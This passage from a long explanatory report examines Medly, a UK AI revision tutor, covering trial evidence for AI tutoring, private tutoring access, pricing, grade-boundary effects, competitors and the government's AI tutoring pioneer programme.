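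Some papers that pool dozens of small studies report much more favourable averages, but a review judged several of these papers fatally flawed (Sawchuk, 2026, *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*). Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced on 1 December 2026 that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition (*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*). One AI tool in the study struggled to give good feedback, according to Tes (*AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*, 2026). However, most families choosing Medly are not choosing between it and a private tutor, so being worse than a human tutor doesn't make it a bad purchase.

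### What separates the good results from the bad?

The most obvious difference is how much time pupils spend using the software. American researchers call this the "five-percent problem", because only about 5% of pupils use learning software as much as its makers recommend. The National Student Support Accelerator cites a study of 181,000 students in which 5% reached the recommended half hour a week on a maths platform and 41% never logged on. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of the 6,000 pupils using Goblins did at least two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour. The regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils, but they weren't randomly assigned and may have been more motivated.

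If Medly's figure of an hour a day is right, its active users practise several times as much as pupils did in any of these school programmes. Without Medly, they would probably have spent some of that hour revising in another way, so the useful comparison is between Medly and that revision.

The better results also tended to come from classrooms where a teacher or tutor was present. An adult can make sure that pupils start, notice when one is stuck, and decide when the hints should stop. The effect of having an adult there is hard to separate from the effect of time spent, because it is often the teacher who gets pupils to put the time in. A teacher's presence is not enough on its own, since most pupils in Tennessee ignored the chatbot even though their sessions had a teacher.

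The evidence from Turkey suggests that giving pupils hints instead of answers prevents harm. But hints have not reliably produced large gains. Khanmigo also withheld answers, and its pupils did not gain much. A hint helps only if the pupil asks for it and then thinks about it.

Finally, it matters how the researchers tested the pupils. A test without AI doesn't make a tutor any better, but it shows what the pupil can do in an exam hall. A standard test weeks later is more convincing than the next question on the same platform, and tends to give a smaller number. For a pupil revising alone, the trials compare like this:

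| Trial | Result | What resembles revising alone | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, UK | 5.5 points ahead of human tutors, possibly by chance | UK teenagers, hints after a mistake | Maths lessons, with a teacher checking every message |
| Maths-Whizz, England | One extra month | Software chooses the next task | Children aged six to ten |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | +0.26 | Current AI model | Teachers led the sessions |
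| Khanmigo, Tennessee | +0.06 to 0.08 | Pupils chose whether to ask for help | Daily sessions for pupils who were behind |
| Python course, Taiwan | +0.15 | Teenagers who had volunteered | Both groups had the AI tutor |
| Course assistant, Maryland | −0.37 in matching courses | Students used it when they liked | Adults, and mostly direct answers |

Based on trials of other products, I think a tutor such as Medly will most likely produce a small gain for pupils who use it steadily and attempt each question before asking for help, and roughly no gain for those who stop using it. Medly's own unpublished trial could overturn this judgement.

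### The trials planned for 2027

Several English trials will test pupils' independent learning more directly. The Education Endowment Foundation began recruiting secondary schools for three of them on 27 November 2026, with the research due in spring and summer 2027. All three deal with cognitive offloading, and the foundation is particularly interested in disadvantaged pupils. The trials are part of a £2.5 million fund for studying how generative AI affects learning, which the foundation mentioned in *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*.

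In one, the research company Verian will compare Year 9 pupils who use Gemini's Guided Learning mode for maths homework over six weeks with pupils who get the usual homework support. Up to 51 schools can take part, and pupils will sit a test in class at the end. In another, the University of Leeds and two partners will compare Year 9 biology learning with and without AI in up to 20 schools. They will test what pupils remember after about three weeks, and how well pupils judge when to leave a task to the AI. Researchers rarely test that judgement, which is important for anyone revising without a teacher.

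A separate trial of Eedi is due to run through the 2026–27 school year. According to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*, it will include about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes at state secondary schools, with a focus on pupils from low-income families. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, so the trial could miss a gain as small as the one in Tennessee.

The trial most relevant to Medly is about GCSE science revision. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began inside the UK government, will work with Year 10 pupils in up to 63 schools. Some will revise with the guided mode of Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, some with the standard mode, and some without AI. All of them will take a test without help one to two weeks after a revision session. The results will show whether guidance makes a difference and whether either mode beats ordinary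 revision.

Copilot and Gemini are general-purpose assistants that lack Medly's exam-board questions and its record of a pupil's weak topics, so a poor result would not rule out a benefit from Medly. A good result for the guided mode would be awkward for the company, since schools might get much of the benefit from software they already have. The test also will not show how months of revision affect a grade. The pupils who take part in 2027 will not normally sit their GCSEs until the summer of 2028.

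## Could Medly reach every UK exam student?

Medly could probably afford to mark practice papers for every GCSE pupil in the country. Persuading their families to pay £25 a month would be harder, and the product doesn't cover all of their exams. If every pupil used it and improved, national grades would rise much less than the pupils' knowledge.

### Who gets private tutoring?

Jung's statement that "almost a third" of 11- to 16-year-olds receive private tutoring almost certainly comes from the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity that has tracked private tutoring since 2005. Its *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of secondary pupils in England and Wales had received tutoring at some point. Only 11% said they had received any in 2025, although the polling ended that June, and 13% said they had in 2024. Jung should therefore have said that almost a third have ever received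 tutoring.

The income gap is also narrower than the founders' story suggests. Among pupils from the best-off households, 30% had had a private tutor, compared with 23% of those from the worst-off. Differences by place and ethnicity are much larger:

| Group | Ever had private tutoring |
|---|---|
| London | 45% |
| Rest of England | 27% |
| Wales | 24% |
| Black pupils | 64% |
| Asian pupils | 50% |
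| White pupils | 20% |
| White pupils in deprived areas | 10% |

Many poorer families evidently manage to pay for tutoring, especially in London. But these percentages probably understate the advantage richer pupils have, because a pupil who once had five lessons counts the same as one who has had a weekly tutor for three years. The poll also left out independent schools, whose pupils mostly come from better-off homes.

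Tutoring inside schools, by contrast, reaches slightly more of the worst-off pupils (22%) than the best-off (19%). Schools are also cutting back, with 58% offering less tutoring than the year before, according to separate polling of teachers in 2025. These cuts are a better argument for a cheap AI tutor than the 29% figure, because the pupils who lose a school tutor are often the ones whose parents can't afford a private one.

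### Does human tutoring work?

One-to-one tuition gives pupils an average of five months' extra progress, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *One to one tuition*, which summarises 123 studies. The benefit is four months in secondary schools, and only two in maths across all ages. The best results came from sessions of about half an hour, three to five times a week for up to ten weeks, linked to what the pupil was doing in class. Small groups cost less and do nearly as well, with an average benefit of four months in the foundation's *Small group tuition*.

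These averages may be slightly too high. Many of the studies had no independent evaluator, and organisations connected with a programme tend to report larger effects. The tuition in the research was also rather different from an hour a week with a private tutor who has never spoken to the pupil's teacher.

England tried large-scale tutoring after the pandemic. The National Tutoring Programme subsidised lessons in schools from November 2020 to August 2024, and the Department for Education estimates that the programme paid towards 6.17 million courses. In *National Tutoring Programme Year 3*, Moore, Morton and colleagues (2024) linked the programme to less than one month of extra progress at GCSE and found no sign that the gain lasted. They think limits in their analysis probably led them to underestimate the effect.

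One likely reason is that pupils got too little tutoring. Moore and colleagues put the most effective amount at more than 20 hours per pupil, but official guidance for the programme's last year recommended 12 to 15. Schools mostly liked it. Lynch, Bradley and colleagues (2024) surveyed senior leaders in participating schools for *National Tutoring Programme Year 4*, and about three-quarters agreed that pupils had found the tutoring beneficial. But schools that dropped out did so mainly because the subsidy fell. When the programme ended, only about one school in six expected to keep offering tutoring, as Booth reported in *Just 1 in 6 schools to offer tutoring after NTP, research suggests*.

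This makes Medly's case look stronger. Human tutoring works well when pupils get plenty of it, but schools stop offering it when the money runs out. Software can offer unlimited hours for very little extra cost. The programme is also a warning, because human tutoring has much better evidence behind it than AI tutoring, yet its measured effect was far smaller once it was offered nationally.

### What does Medly cost?

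Medly sells access by the month or until the end of an exam season. Phone users may see a lower price, because AppTail's *Medly*, which collects App Store data, lists UK subscriptions at £9.99 a month. It is unclear what the cheaper plan includes. The US listing has one at $9.99 and a separate "Pro" plan at $24.99, so it may well leave something out. These are the UK prices from the past year:

| Date | Plan | Price | Source |
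|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Monthly | £24.99 | Medly AI |
| December 2025 | Until 31 July 2026 | £150, shown as half of £300 | Medly AI |
| Undated | Until 31 July 2026 | £80 | Tutopiya |
| May 2026 | Monthly | £24.99 | MyEdSpace |
| May 2026 | To the end of the 2027 school year | £200 | MyEdSpace |
| After April 2026 | Phone subscription | £9.99 a month or £95.90 a year | AppTail |

The drop from £150 to £80 may simply reflect how little of the exam season remained.

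According to Tutopiya, pupils who don't pay get all of Medly's textbooks and its "Learn" mode, with a daily limit on the AI features. MyEdSpace also lists the mock exams as free. The free version is useful, but it limits the AI marking and conversation that make Medly resemble a tutor.

Tutopiya also mentions bursaries for 50 students a month who can't afford a subscription. If that means 50 new students each month, Medly helps 600 a year. England, Wales and Northern Ireland have nearly 790,000 people aged 16. If a quarter of them come from low-income families, the bursaries reach about three in every thousand of those low-income students.

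A school could pay instead. Medly has a teacher dashboard and sells licences in bulk, but schools have to ask for a price. At £150 each, a year group of 180 would cost £27,000, though a school would surely negotiate a discount. Tutopiya, a competitor, charges schools about £4.30 per student a month, or roughly £9,300 a year for the same group.

### Is it really 5% of the cost of a tutor?

Medly AI compares a month of its software, at £25, with ten hours of private tuition at £50 an hour. Its arithmetic is correct, since £25 is 5% of the £500 the tuition would cost.

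Ten hours a month is a lot of tutoring, though. The intensive programmes in the research run three to five half-hour sessions a week, or 6.5 to 11 hours a month. A family that buys one hour a week pays about £217 a month, so Medly costs 12% as much. Medly's price also covers all its subjects, while a tutor usually teaches one or two, so a pupil who needs help in five would save more than the headline figure.

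A bigger problem is that the comparison equates access to software with an hour with a teacher. A fairer test is how much progress each pound buys. A ten-week course like those in the research takes 15 to 25 hours, so it would cost £750 to £1,250 at Medly's assumed rate, for an average gain of four months' progress in secondary schools. Three months of Medly costs £75. To match that value, the software would need to produce between a quarter and two-fifths of a month of extra progress.

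That is a low standard, and a pupil who uses Medly steadily may well meet it. But because it is so low, Medly could be excellent value and still leave the gap between rich and poor pupils almost as wide as before. A tutored pupil would be more than three months ahead of one who had only the app. The tutored pupil's parents can also easily buy the app, as some Mumsnet users discussing it had done.

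### How many pupils is "every"?

The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, counted 1,130,316 GCSE students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in summer 2026 (JCQ, 2026). The population of 16-year-olds there was only 787,135, so at least 343,000 candidates were older or younger. Many of them were resitting English or maths. Resit students are among the students who most need a patient tutor, because resits have a poor success rate. In England, 21.0% of the 17-year-olds who retook English language in 2026 and 16.4% of those who retook maths got a grade 4 or above, according to Ofqual's *GCSE, level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026).

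A-levels add perhaps 300,000 people, estimated from nearly 900,000 entries a year and the usual three subjects per student. Together, GCSEs and A-levels have about 1.4 million candidates a year.

Medly has gained 400,000 UK users since 2023, over three exam seasons. About 2.3 million people reached GCSE age in that time, so Medly has signed up at most about one in six of them. Its user count equals more than a quarter of the UK's exam students, but that comparison is misleading because the count includes users from earlier seasons.

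Tutopiya, a competitor, gives a more useful number for Medly, 90,000 monthly active users, alongside a total of more than 300,000 students. Its page is undated and doesn't give a source, but the monthly figure is plausible because Medly's message count suggests tens of thousands of daily users, which would fit 90,000 a month. That is about 6% of a year's candidates.

The sums for reaching everybody are as follows:

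| If... | Then... |
|---|---|
| Every GCSE student bought a £150 pass | Families would pay £170 million a year |
| Every GCSE and A-level student bought a £200 pass | Families would pay about £280 million a year |
| One in ten of the 90,000 active users bought a £200 pass | Medly would take £1.8 million |
| Medly spent its whole £5.9 million round on free £150 passes | About 39,000 pupils would benefit, or 3.5% of GCSE students |

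The last row uses the price to families, and Medly's costs are much lower. In its marking study, marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120. At that rate, marking 20 practice papers for every GCSE student would cost between $23,000 and $2.7 million. Medly also pays for staff, advertising and the tutor's conversations, but marking is cheap enough that a company, a charity or a government could give it away.

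Medly's investors need it to charge somebody. If families pay, the pupils Jung describes are the least likely to get the full product. If schools or the state pay, Medly has to convince buyers who will want better evidence than a survey of its users. The government also has its own plans for free AI tutoring tools in schools.

### Who is left out?

Scotland, with about 8% of the UK's population, is the largest omission. Medly doesn't cover Highers or, as Dow confirms, National 5s, so it can't reach every UK exam student until it adds Scotland's separate exam system.

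Coverage of the other nations depends on the exam board. Dow lists AQA, Edexcel, OCR and WJEC, the main Welsh board, along with the international courses. MyEdSpace's list leaves out WJEC. Neither list includes CCEA, the Northern Irish board, so many pupils there would be practising for another board's exams. Medly's App Store listing gives English as the only language, which is a drawback for pupils in Wales who sit their exams in Welsh.

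In December 2025, Medly listed nine major subjects: maths, English language, English literature, the three sciences, history, geography and economics. It advised pupils to check that their exam board was available for each one. Dow says it offers no modern languages. Most GCSE pupils take maths, English and science, so a typical pupil could use Medly for well over half of their exams, but not for French or art. Medly also does not appear to cover Tech Awards, vocational courses in subjects such as travel or health care that pupils often take alongside GCSEs. JCQ reported 338,923 Tech Award results in summer 2026.

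Devices are a smaller obstacle. The phone app needs only iOS 14, which Apple released in 2020, and takes up 8 megabytes. But a pupil who shares a laptop with siblings will mostly get the phone app's multiple-choice questions. Medly had also not told Apple which accessibility features the app supports, so a pupil with poor eyesight couldn't check for the ones they need before downloading it.

### What happens to grades if everybody improves?

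A pupil who earns more marks can move up a grade, but the way exam boards set grade boundaries makes it much harder for a whole country's pupils to move up together.

Each summer, senior examiners compare pupils' work with work from earlier years, and the boards use statistics to estimate how a year group of similar ability should do. They do this so that a grade 7 means the same every year, even if one year's paper is harder. National results therefore barely move. JCQ reported that 22.0% of GCSE results in 2026 were at grade 7 or A and above, compared with 21.9% the year before. The share at grade 4 or C and above fell from 67.4% to 67.3%.

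Suppose a grade 7 in physics requires 120 marks out of 200. A pupil who goes from 115 marks to 123 with the help of a very good tutor gets a 7. But if every pupil in the country gained eight marks, the statistics would look the same as if the paper had been easier. The exam boards might then raise the boundary to 128, and the pupil with 123 marks would get a 6 despite knowing more physics.

The effect is a bigger problem if only some pupils have the tutor. If half of them gain eight marks, and the two halves are otherwise alike, the average rises by four and the boundary might rise by about four too. Users are then four marks better off against the boundary, and everyone else is four marks worse off. This hardly matters at Medly's present size, because if 6% of pupils gained eight marks each, the boundary would move by about half a mark. But a successful paid tutor would do some harm to pupils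 who can't afford it, which is Jung's complaint about private tuition.

Real exams are slightly less mechanical than this, because examiners may notice that the work has improved. But small changes are hard to see across thousands of scripts, so England has a separate test to look for them.

### How can officials tell that pupils really know more?

The National Reference Test measures how well a sample of Year 11 pupils do in English and maths each spring. The questions are kept secret and stay largely the same each year, so a rise in scores can't come from an easier paper. *National Reference Test Results Digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) reports that more than 13,000 pupils at over 330 schools sat the test between 20 February and 9 March 2026. Ofqual compares the results with those from 2017, the first year of the test. If attainment has clearly changed, Ofqual can tell exam boards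 to let grades change too.

That had never happened before 2026, according to Ofqual's guide for teachers, *The National Reference Test*. Results from the test had already shown a significant improvement in maths at grade 7 in 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, Ofqual decided the trend was secure and told the boards to take it into account when setting some maths boundaries, as it explained in *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026). Schools Week's *GCSE results day 2026* (2026) quotes the regulator calling the change "a genuine improvement in what students know, understand and can do".

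The share of 16-year-olds in England with a 7 or above in maths then rose by 0.8 percentage points. This came to more than 6,000 extra pupils, according to the government's press release, *Maths excellence as thousands achieve high grades at GCSE* (2026). In English, by contrast, performance at grade 4 was significantly lower than in 2017. Ofqual accepts in its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) that this could have justified slightly tougher grading, but it chose to be cautious and made no adjustment.

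A national improvement caused by AI tutors could therefore show up in grades, depending on how many pupils improved. If every pupil improved by 0.10 standard deviations in maths, and a fifth of them would otherwise have got a 7 or above, that share would rise by nearly three percentage points. The test should detect a rise that large, since Ofqual acted on a much smaller change in 2026. If only one pupil in ten improved by the same amount, the share would rise by about 0.3 points, which would be easy to miss.

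The reference test is over by early March, so it won't measure the progress pupils make in April and May, when many do most of their revision. It also doesn't cover physics or English literature, the subjects in which Medly reports its largest gains. Ofqual waited for a trend lasting several years before it acted, so the first year groups to benefit from the tutor would probably get no credit for it in their grades.

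Pupils still benefit from learning more when others do too. A pupil who understands more chemistry will find A-level chemistry easier, whatever grade they got at 16. But Medly could deliver an improvement of "at least an entire grade" only for some pupils, not for all of them at once.

### Who else is selling exam help?

Medly has many competitors, several of them larger or cheaper. Save My Exams, an established revision site, says that more than two million students, teachers and parents trust it. It has over 150,000 resources written by teachers and examiners, and now offers AI marking. It also advertises that 97% of its members report better grades, based on a survey of 1,917 students. That is well above Medly's 74%, but this kind of evidence is not a good basis for choosing between them.

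MyEdSpace sells live online lessons with human teachers. It raised $15 million in September 2025, nearly twice as much as Medly, and planned to spend some of it on AI learning tools, according to Orrick's *MyEdSpace Raises $15M (£11.9M) in Series A Funding* (2025). Pupils don't use cameras or microphones, so the lessons are more like lectures with questions than private tutoring.

Publishers have their own advantage because schools already use their books. Oxford University Press's *Offering AI-powered interactive revision with Oxford Revise Exam Tutor* describes an AI tutor based on the publisher's revision guides. The tutor began as a free pilot for AQA GCSE science in summer 2025.

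Prices for other services vary widely, as the websites of Adapt and Atom Learning and Up Learn's *Pricing* page show:

| Service | What it offers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| AI Buddy (Tutopiya) | AI practice and marking, mostly for the IGCSE | About £20 a year |
| Adapt | Revision timetable and teacher-written notes | Free version, or £89.99 for the 2027 exams |
| Medly | AI tutor and marking | Free version, or £24.99 a month |
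| Atom Learning | Planned revision for GCSEs | £39.99 to £69.99 a month |
| Up Learn | Video lessons and quizzes, with AI and human tutors | £49.99 a month for GCSE combined science |
| MyEdSpace | Live lessons with teachers | From £5 an hour |

Medly's price is in the middle of this range. It could charge more and still be cheaper than some rivals, but that would make it harder to reach every student.

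Medly's most serious competition may come from general chatbots. OpenAI added a free study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Gemini and Copilot also have guided modes. Many pupils already have one of these assistants on their phone, so they can try it for free before paying for Medly.

Medly's own research makes this competition look stronger. Fox and colleagues found that some models mark about as consistently as an examiner, and anyone can use those models. Pupils can try them at home with the many past papers and mark schemes that exam boards publish for free. The researchers also released part of their benchmark publicly, so rivals can use it to check their own marking.

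### What could keep Medly ahead?

Medly's best immediate advantage over a general chatbot is convenience. A pupil using a chatbot has to find the right paper, copy in the mark scheme, photograph the answer and decide what to practise next. Many tired 16-year-olds would give up partway through. Medly has the questions ready, marks the answers and keeps a record of weak topics. That may be worth £25 a month to a family that can afford it, but general assistants are getting better at doing these steps themselves.

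Content for each exam board is harder for a chatbot company to match, because producing it takes people who know the British syllabuses. But that content doesn't protect Medly from Save My Exams or a publisher, which have larger libraries and teachers who write the material rather than check it.

Pupil data looks more promising. Besides its double-marked answers, Medly has a record of how pupils respond to its tutor, so it can see which mistakes are common, which hints lead to a correct answer and where pupils give up. A rival can't buy that record. Marking alone, though, may not require a huge collection. The university researchers needed only about 3,900 graded examples to train small open models to mark as well as a person, and an exam board has many more marked scripts than Medly does.

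The tutor's design also matters, particularly how well it holds back an answer without annoying the pupil. But competitors can copy a good design, and all the large chatbot companies are working on the same problem. The advantage would last longer if Medly could prove that pupils learn more from its version, which is another reason to publish its trial.

Building its own models would make Medly less dependent on suppliers that also compete with it. It could reduce the cost of each conversation, which would allow a more generous free version. But a model trained in 2027 might fall behind the general ones within months, and Medly might have spent much of its $8 million on something it could have rented for a few dollars per thousand papers. Small models for marking and choosing questions seem a safer investment than a rival to Gemini. They would also do more for pupils who can't pay, if Medly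 passes on the savings.

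## What does the government want from AI tutors such as Medly?

Medly is one of eight suppliers that the government is paying to help work out what a good AI tutor for schools should do. Ministers want such tutors in England's schools by the end of 2027, mainly for pupils whose families can't afford a private tutor. Ministers have not agreed to buy Medly's product or anyone else's.

### From announcement to contracts

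The Department for Education (DfE) announced the plan on 26 January 2026. According to the UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, trials would begin in secondary schools later that year, and schools would get the finished tools by the end of 2027. In February, the DfE (2026) asked companies for information to help shape its plans.

The UK government called for bids on 16 April in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. It limited the work to English, maths, science and modern foreign languages for Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15). Up to eight organisations would get £300,000 each. Officials approached some companies directly, and others had until noon on 5 May to register their interest.

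The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handled the contracts, received 53 bids and chose eight suppliers in mid-June. Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026) gives the total cost as £2.4 million before tax, and Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* gives it as £2.88 million including 20% VAT. Medly's share is £300,000 before tax, and its contract runs until 31 March 2027.

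### Where does the figure of 450,000 pupils come from?

Ministers say AI tutors could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year. In January, the government based that figure on pupils on free school meals in Years 9, 10 and 11. By April, it was using the same figure for Years 9 and 10 alone, as Schools Week's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reported. *AI Classroom Tutors*, a page from the government's Incubator for AI, also applies the figure to just those two years. The incubator builds AI tools for public services and runs the tutoring programme with the Department for Education (DfE).

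The two versions can't both be right. About 25.7% of pupils in England qualify for free school meals. If the 450,000 pupils are spread over three year groups, there are 150,000 in each, which implies a total year group of about 584,000. That is plausible for England's state schools. Two year groups would need 225,000 each, which implies a total of about 875,000 per year group, more than all the 16-year-olds in England, Wales and Northern Ireland combined. The government seems to have dropped Year 11 from the programme without changing the number. A figure for Years 9 and 10 would be closer to 300,000.

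Both figures assume that every eligible child gets a tutor and uses it. In the Tennessee trial, pupils had an AI tutor available every day but mostly ignored it, so the number who benefit could be far smaller.

The programme's contracts are about pupils in England, and all the partner schools must be there. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* implies a wider reach by describing tools for schools across the UK, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own school systems.

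### What does Medly have to do for the money?

The contract pays for research. According to the award notice for DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the work does "not include the provision of AI Tutoring Tools", which the government would buy separately. Each supplier works with teachers to improve a product it already has, and helps write a common standard for AI tutors. The incubator particularly wants to find out how a tutor can follow what a class is studying, and how it can share information about pupils' progress without compromising their privacy.

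Medly therefore has no guaranteed customer when the contract ends. The government could buy from Medly, from another of the eight, from a company that never took part, or from nobody. It will have nine months to judge the research, buy the tools and get them into schools by its own deadline, which is tight for software meant for hundreds of thousands of children.

In its tender notice, DSIT required every bidder to bring three or four state-funded partner schools with at least 500 pupils between them in Years 9 and 10. At least three had to have an above-average share of pupils on free school meals, and no more than one could select its pupils by ability. The schools also needed an adequate rating from Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, and no unresolved safeguarding problems. None of the coverage names Medly's partners.

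If no school works with two suppliers, the programme has at least 24 schools and 4,000 pupils in the right year groups. This should be plenty to find out what confuses pupils or wastes teachers' time. But the inspection rules exclude some of the schools that are struggling most, where a tutor might be especially useful and hard to introduce. DSIT can add more schools from September 2026, including some in poorer areas or with less developed technology.

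The contract splits the results between the government and the supplier:

| What the work produces | Who owns it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The shared standard for AI tutors | The government | Other companies, through the Reading Room |
| Information that schools and others in the programme share with suppliers | The government | Other companies, through the Reading Room |
| New software created for a prototype tutor | The supplier | The supplier |

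The "Reading Room" is an online collection of the programme's findings, which the DfE hosts alongside its other material for AI developers. It is meant to spare companies outside the programme from paying for the same research again. Save My Exams could learn from Medly's work in schools without winning a contract, and Medly can learn from the other seven suppliers. Sharing findings is a fair condition for public money, and Medly keeps the software. How much this helps Medly's rivals depends on how detailed the findings are. A record of which hints pupils ignored could save a rival months of testing, while a general rule that hints should be short would be of little use.

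### The suppliers, and Google's departure

The eight suppliers DSIT chose in June were Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Google, Learn Anything, Medly, Pearson and Zero Gravity. Some have advantages over Medly. Pearson owns Edexcel, one of the exam boards whose papers Medly prepares pupils for, and Computer Weekly reports that Pearson is working with the AI company Anthropic. Eedi has already published a trial of AI tutoring in UK schools. ElevenLabs is best known for computer-generated voices, which could help pupils who find reading difficult or are practising a language.

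Some reports mention only six companies. The government's publicity in late June concentrated on the UK-based suppliers and left out Google and Flint.

Google then dropped out altogether, and PA Consulting replaced it. Kenney's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* first reported the change in late July, but it probably happened at the start of that month. The procurement record shows that DSIT published a termination notice on 2 July and a new version of the award notice nine minutes later.

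The government refused to discuss the negotiations, but said it would be wrong to offer one supplier "different, more preferable terms", and that when it can't agree terms it moves to the next suitable bidder. This strongly implies that Google had asked for something the others didn't get. Google did not reply to Schools Week, and its request is not publicly known. It may have disliked the rules on sharing findings, but disputes over liability or pupil data are just as possible.

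PA Consulting is a surprising replacement because it is a consultancy, and the tender required a product that secondary pupils were already using. The rules allowed joint bids, so PA may have a partner with a suitable tutor.

### Who runs the programme now?

The DfE is probably now responsible for the programme, although no public statement confirms this. It ran the programme jointly with DSIT until the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in the week of 20 July 2026.

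The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, divides DSIT's work among several departments. The Cabinet Office takes responsibility for the use of AI in the public sector, while the Government Digital Service goes to the culture department. The fact sheet mentions neither the tutoring programme nor the Incubator for AI. Kenney thought the programme might go to the DfE or to the new business and science department. The Cabinet Office is also a plausible home for the incubator's share, since the new AI minister works there, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. In early August, a committee of MPs was still asking where DSIT's teams would go, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported.

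Contracts normally pass to whichever department inherits the work, so Medly should still get its £300,000. The greater risk is delay, because the shared standard and the later purchase both need a department to take charge of them, and the programme lost one of its two sponsors about a month after choosing its suppliers.

### What will the national benchmarks test?

The incubator is also building tests, which it calls "Sovereign Education Benchmarks", for the AI models behind the tutors. The tests will give every model the same realistic exchanges with pupils, including some in which a child's safety may be at stake, and score the replies against written criteria. Teachers are helping to write both the exchanges and the criteria.

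The incubator has not published any questions, but one might resemble the earlier chemistry example, in which a pupil forgets to convert 250 cm³ into litres. One model might reply with "How many cubic centimetres make a litre?" and another with the answer, 0.40. Both replies are accurate, so an ordinary test of chemistry knowledge would not distinguish between them, but a test of teaching could score the first much higher.

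Benchmarks like these would be fairer than companies' own surveys because they would test every model in the same way. But they score the tutor's reply and don't measure whether the pupil learned from it. It is also unclear whether the incubator will test complete products or only the models inside them. Medly uses seven models, so a score for one of them would be a poor measure of the tutor that pupils use.

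The incubator says the benchmarks will be used to check that the technology meets minimum standards before trials, and are not yet meant to help schools choose a product. In July 2026 the work was still in "discovery", the earliest stage of a government project, although the suppliers were due to start testing in schools that summer.

Finding the teachers is expensive. Booth reported in *Randstad returns* that DSIT had given the recruitment agency Randstad a two-month contract to find hundreds of them for £900,000, three times what each supplier gets for about nine months of research. The government had dropped Randstad from the National Tutoring Programme in 2022 after a difficult year.

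Another contract has a similar description but will not produce a test of AI tutors. On 24 August, Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reported that a consultancy would write national standards for how teachers should use AI and other technology safely and effectively. The £300,000 sum is the same as Medly's by coincidence. The contract may be the one in Stotles' *Developing a Digital and Data Skills Pathway contract*, which is for a national framework of digital skills and runs to March 2027. But that contract has a budget of up to £500,000, and neither source gives enough detail to confirm a match.

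### What does being selected show about Medly?

Medly's selection shows that it had a working product and persuaded officials that it could improve the product with schools. The tender was for software that secondary pupils already used, such as a feedback tool, a question generator or a system for tracking progress, and Medly's product does all three. Bidders also needed strong expertise in teaching, experience in English schools and at least three suitable partner schools. Beating most of the 53 bidders on those terms is an achievement for a company that sold subscriptions only to individual pupils six months earlier.

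DSIT's selection of Medly does not show that the tutor raises grades. The published criteria concern expertise, scale and product maturity, and did not require a trial with a comparison group. The award notice describes AI tutors on the market as "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base", and adds that few offer full tutoring. That description covers the whole market, including the companies DSIT had just chosen.

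Medly can fairly tell parents and schools that the government picked it for a research programme, but calling the product government-approved would be misleading.

### Why does the programme leave out exam-year pupils?

Neither the call for bids nor the tender explains why the government dropped Year 11, but there are sensible reasons to start earlier. A Year 10 pupil who has misunderstood ratios has more than a year to put it right. Schools are also less likely to try unproven software on pupils who are about to take their GCSEs.

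This is an awkward fit for Medly, whose main customers are in the exam years. Many Year 9 pupils have not started their GCSE courses and are still following the national curriculum, which sets out what state schools should teach before then, so predicted papers are no use to them. Medly's "Learn and Practice" mode is much closer to what they need, but its content follows exam boards' specifications, so the company will probably have to write new lessons. It also doesn't appear to teach modern languages, one of the four subject areas in the programme. It's unclear from the notices whether each supplier has to cover all four.

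The government also expects pupils to use the tools differently. The April announcement describes "classroom ready" tutors and testing under teacher supervision. But Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's most senior official, told MPs that the programme was about work outside the classroom, such as homework, and that she did not expect rows of pupils using screens. Medly is better suited to homework. In lessons, it would need to fit the teacher's plan for that day, and its teacher dashboard would matter as much as its chat panel.

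Younger pupils who get used to Medly at school in Year 10 could become valuable customers, because they may buy a subscription in Year 11, when the free tool might no longer cover them. If the government later extends free tutoring to Year 11, as it suggested in January, Medly's paid product would compete with a free one, and Medly would be much better off if it supplied the free product itself.

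### Will the programme find out whether AI tutors work?

Officials will probably learn whether teachers and pupils can use the tools, but they will struggle to measure the effect on grades before the national rollout. The contracts end in March 2027 and the government wants the tools in schools by the end of that year, but pupils in Year 10 in 2026–27 will normally not sit their GCSEs until summer 2028. Officials will therefore have to rely on shorter tests, pupils' use of the tools and teachers' opinions.

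The suppliers will report on their own impact at the end of the pilot, and they have an obvious reason to present it favourably. The incubator also promises rigorous trials in schools, some of them through the DfE's EdTech Testbeds. More than 1,000 schools and colleges will test technology in that scheme, which is worth up to £23 million. The trials could be far more convincing than the suppliers' reports if outside researchers run them and include a comparison group.

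The incubator promised updates in summer 2026. By early December, the names of the suppliers that won contracts were public, but no report on their progress in schools appears to have come out.

### The case for the programme

In 2024–25, 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5 in GCSE English and maths, compared with 52.8% of other pupils (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). As schools cut back on human tutoring, a good AI tutor could reach pupils who would otherwise have no tutor.

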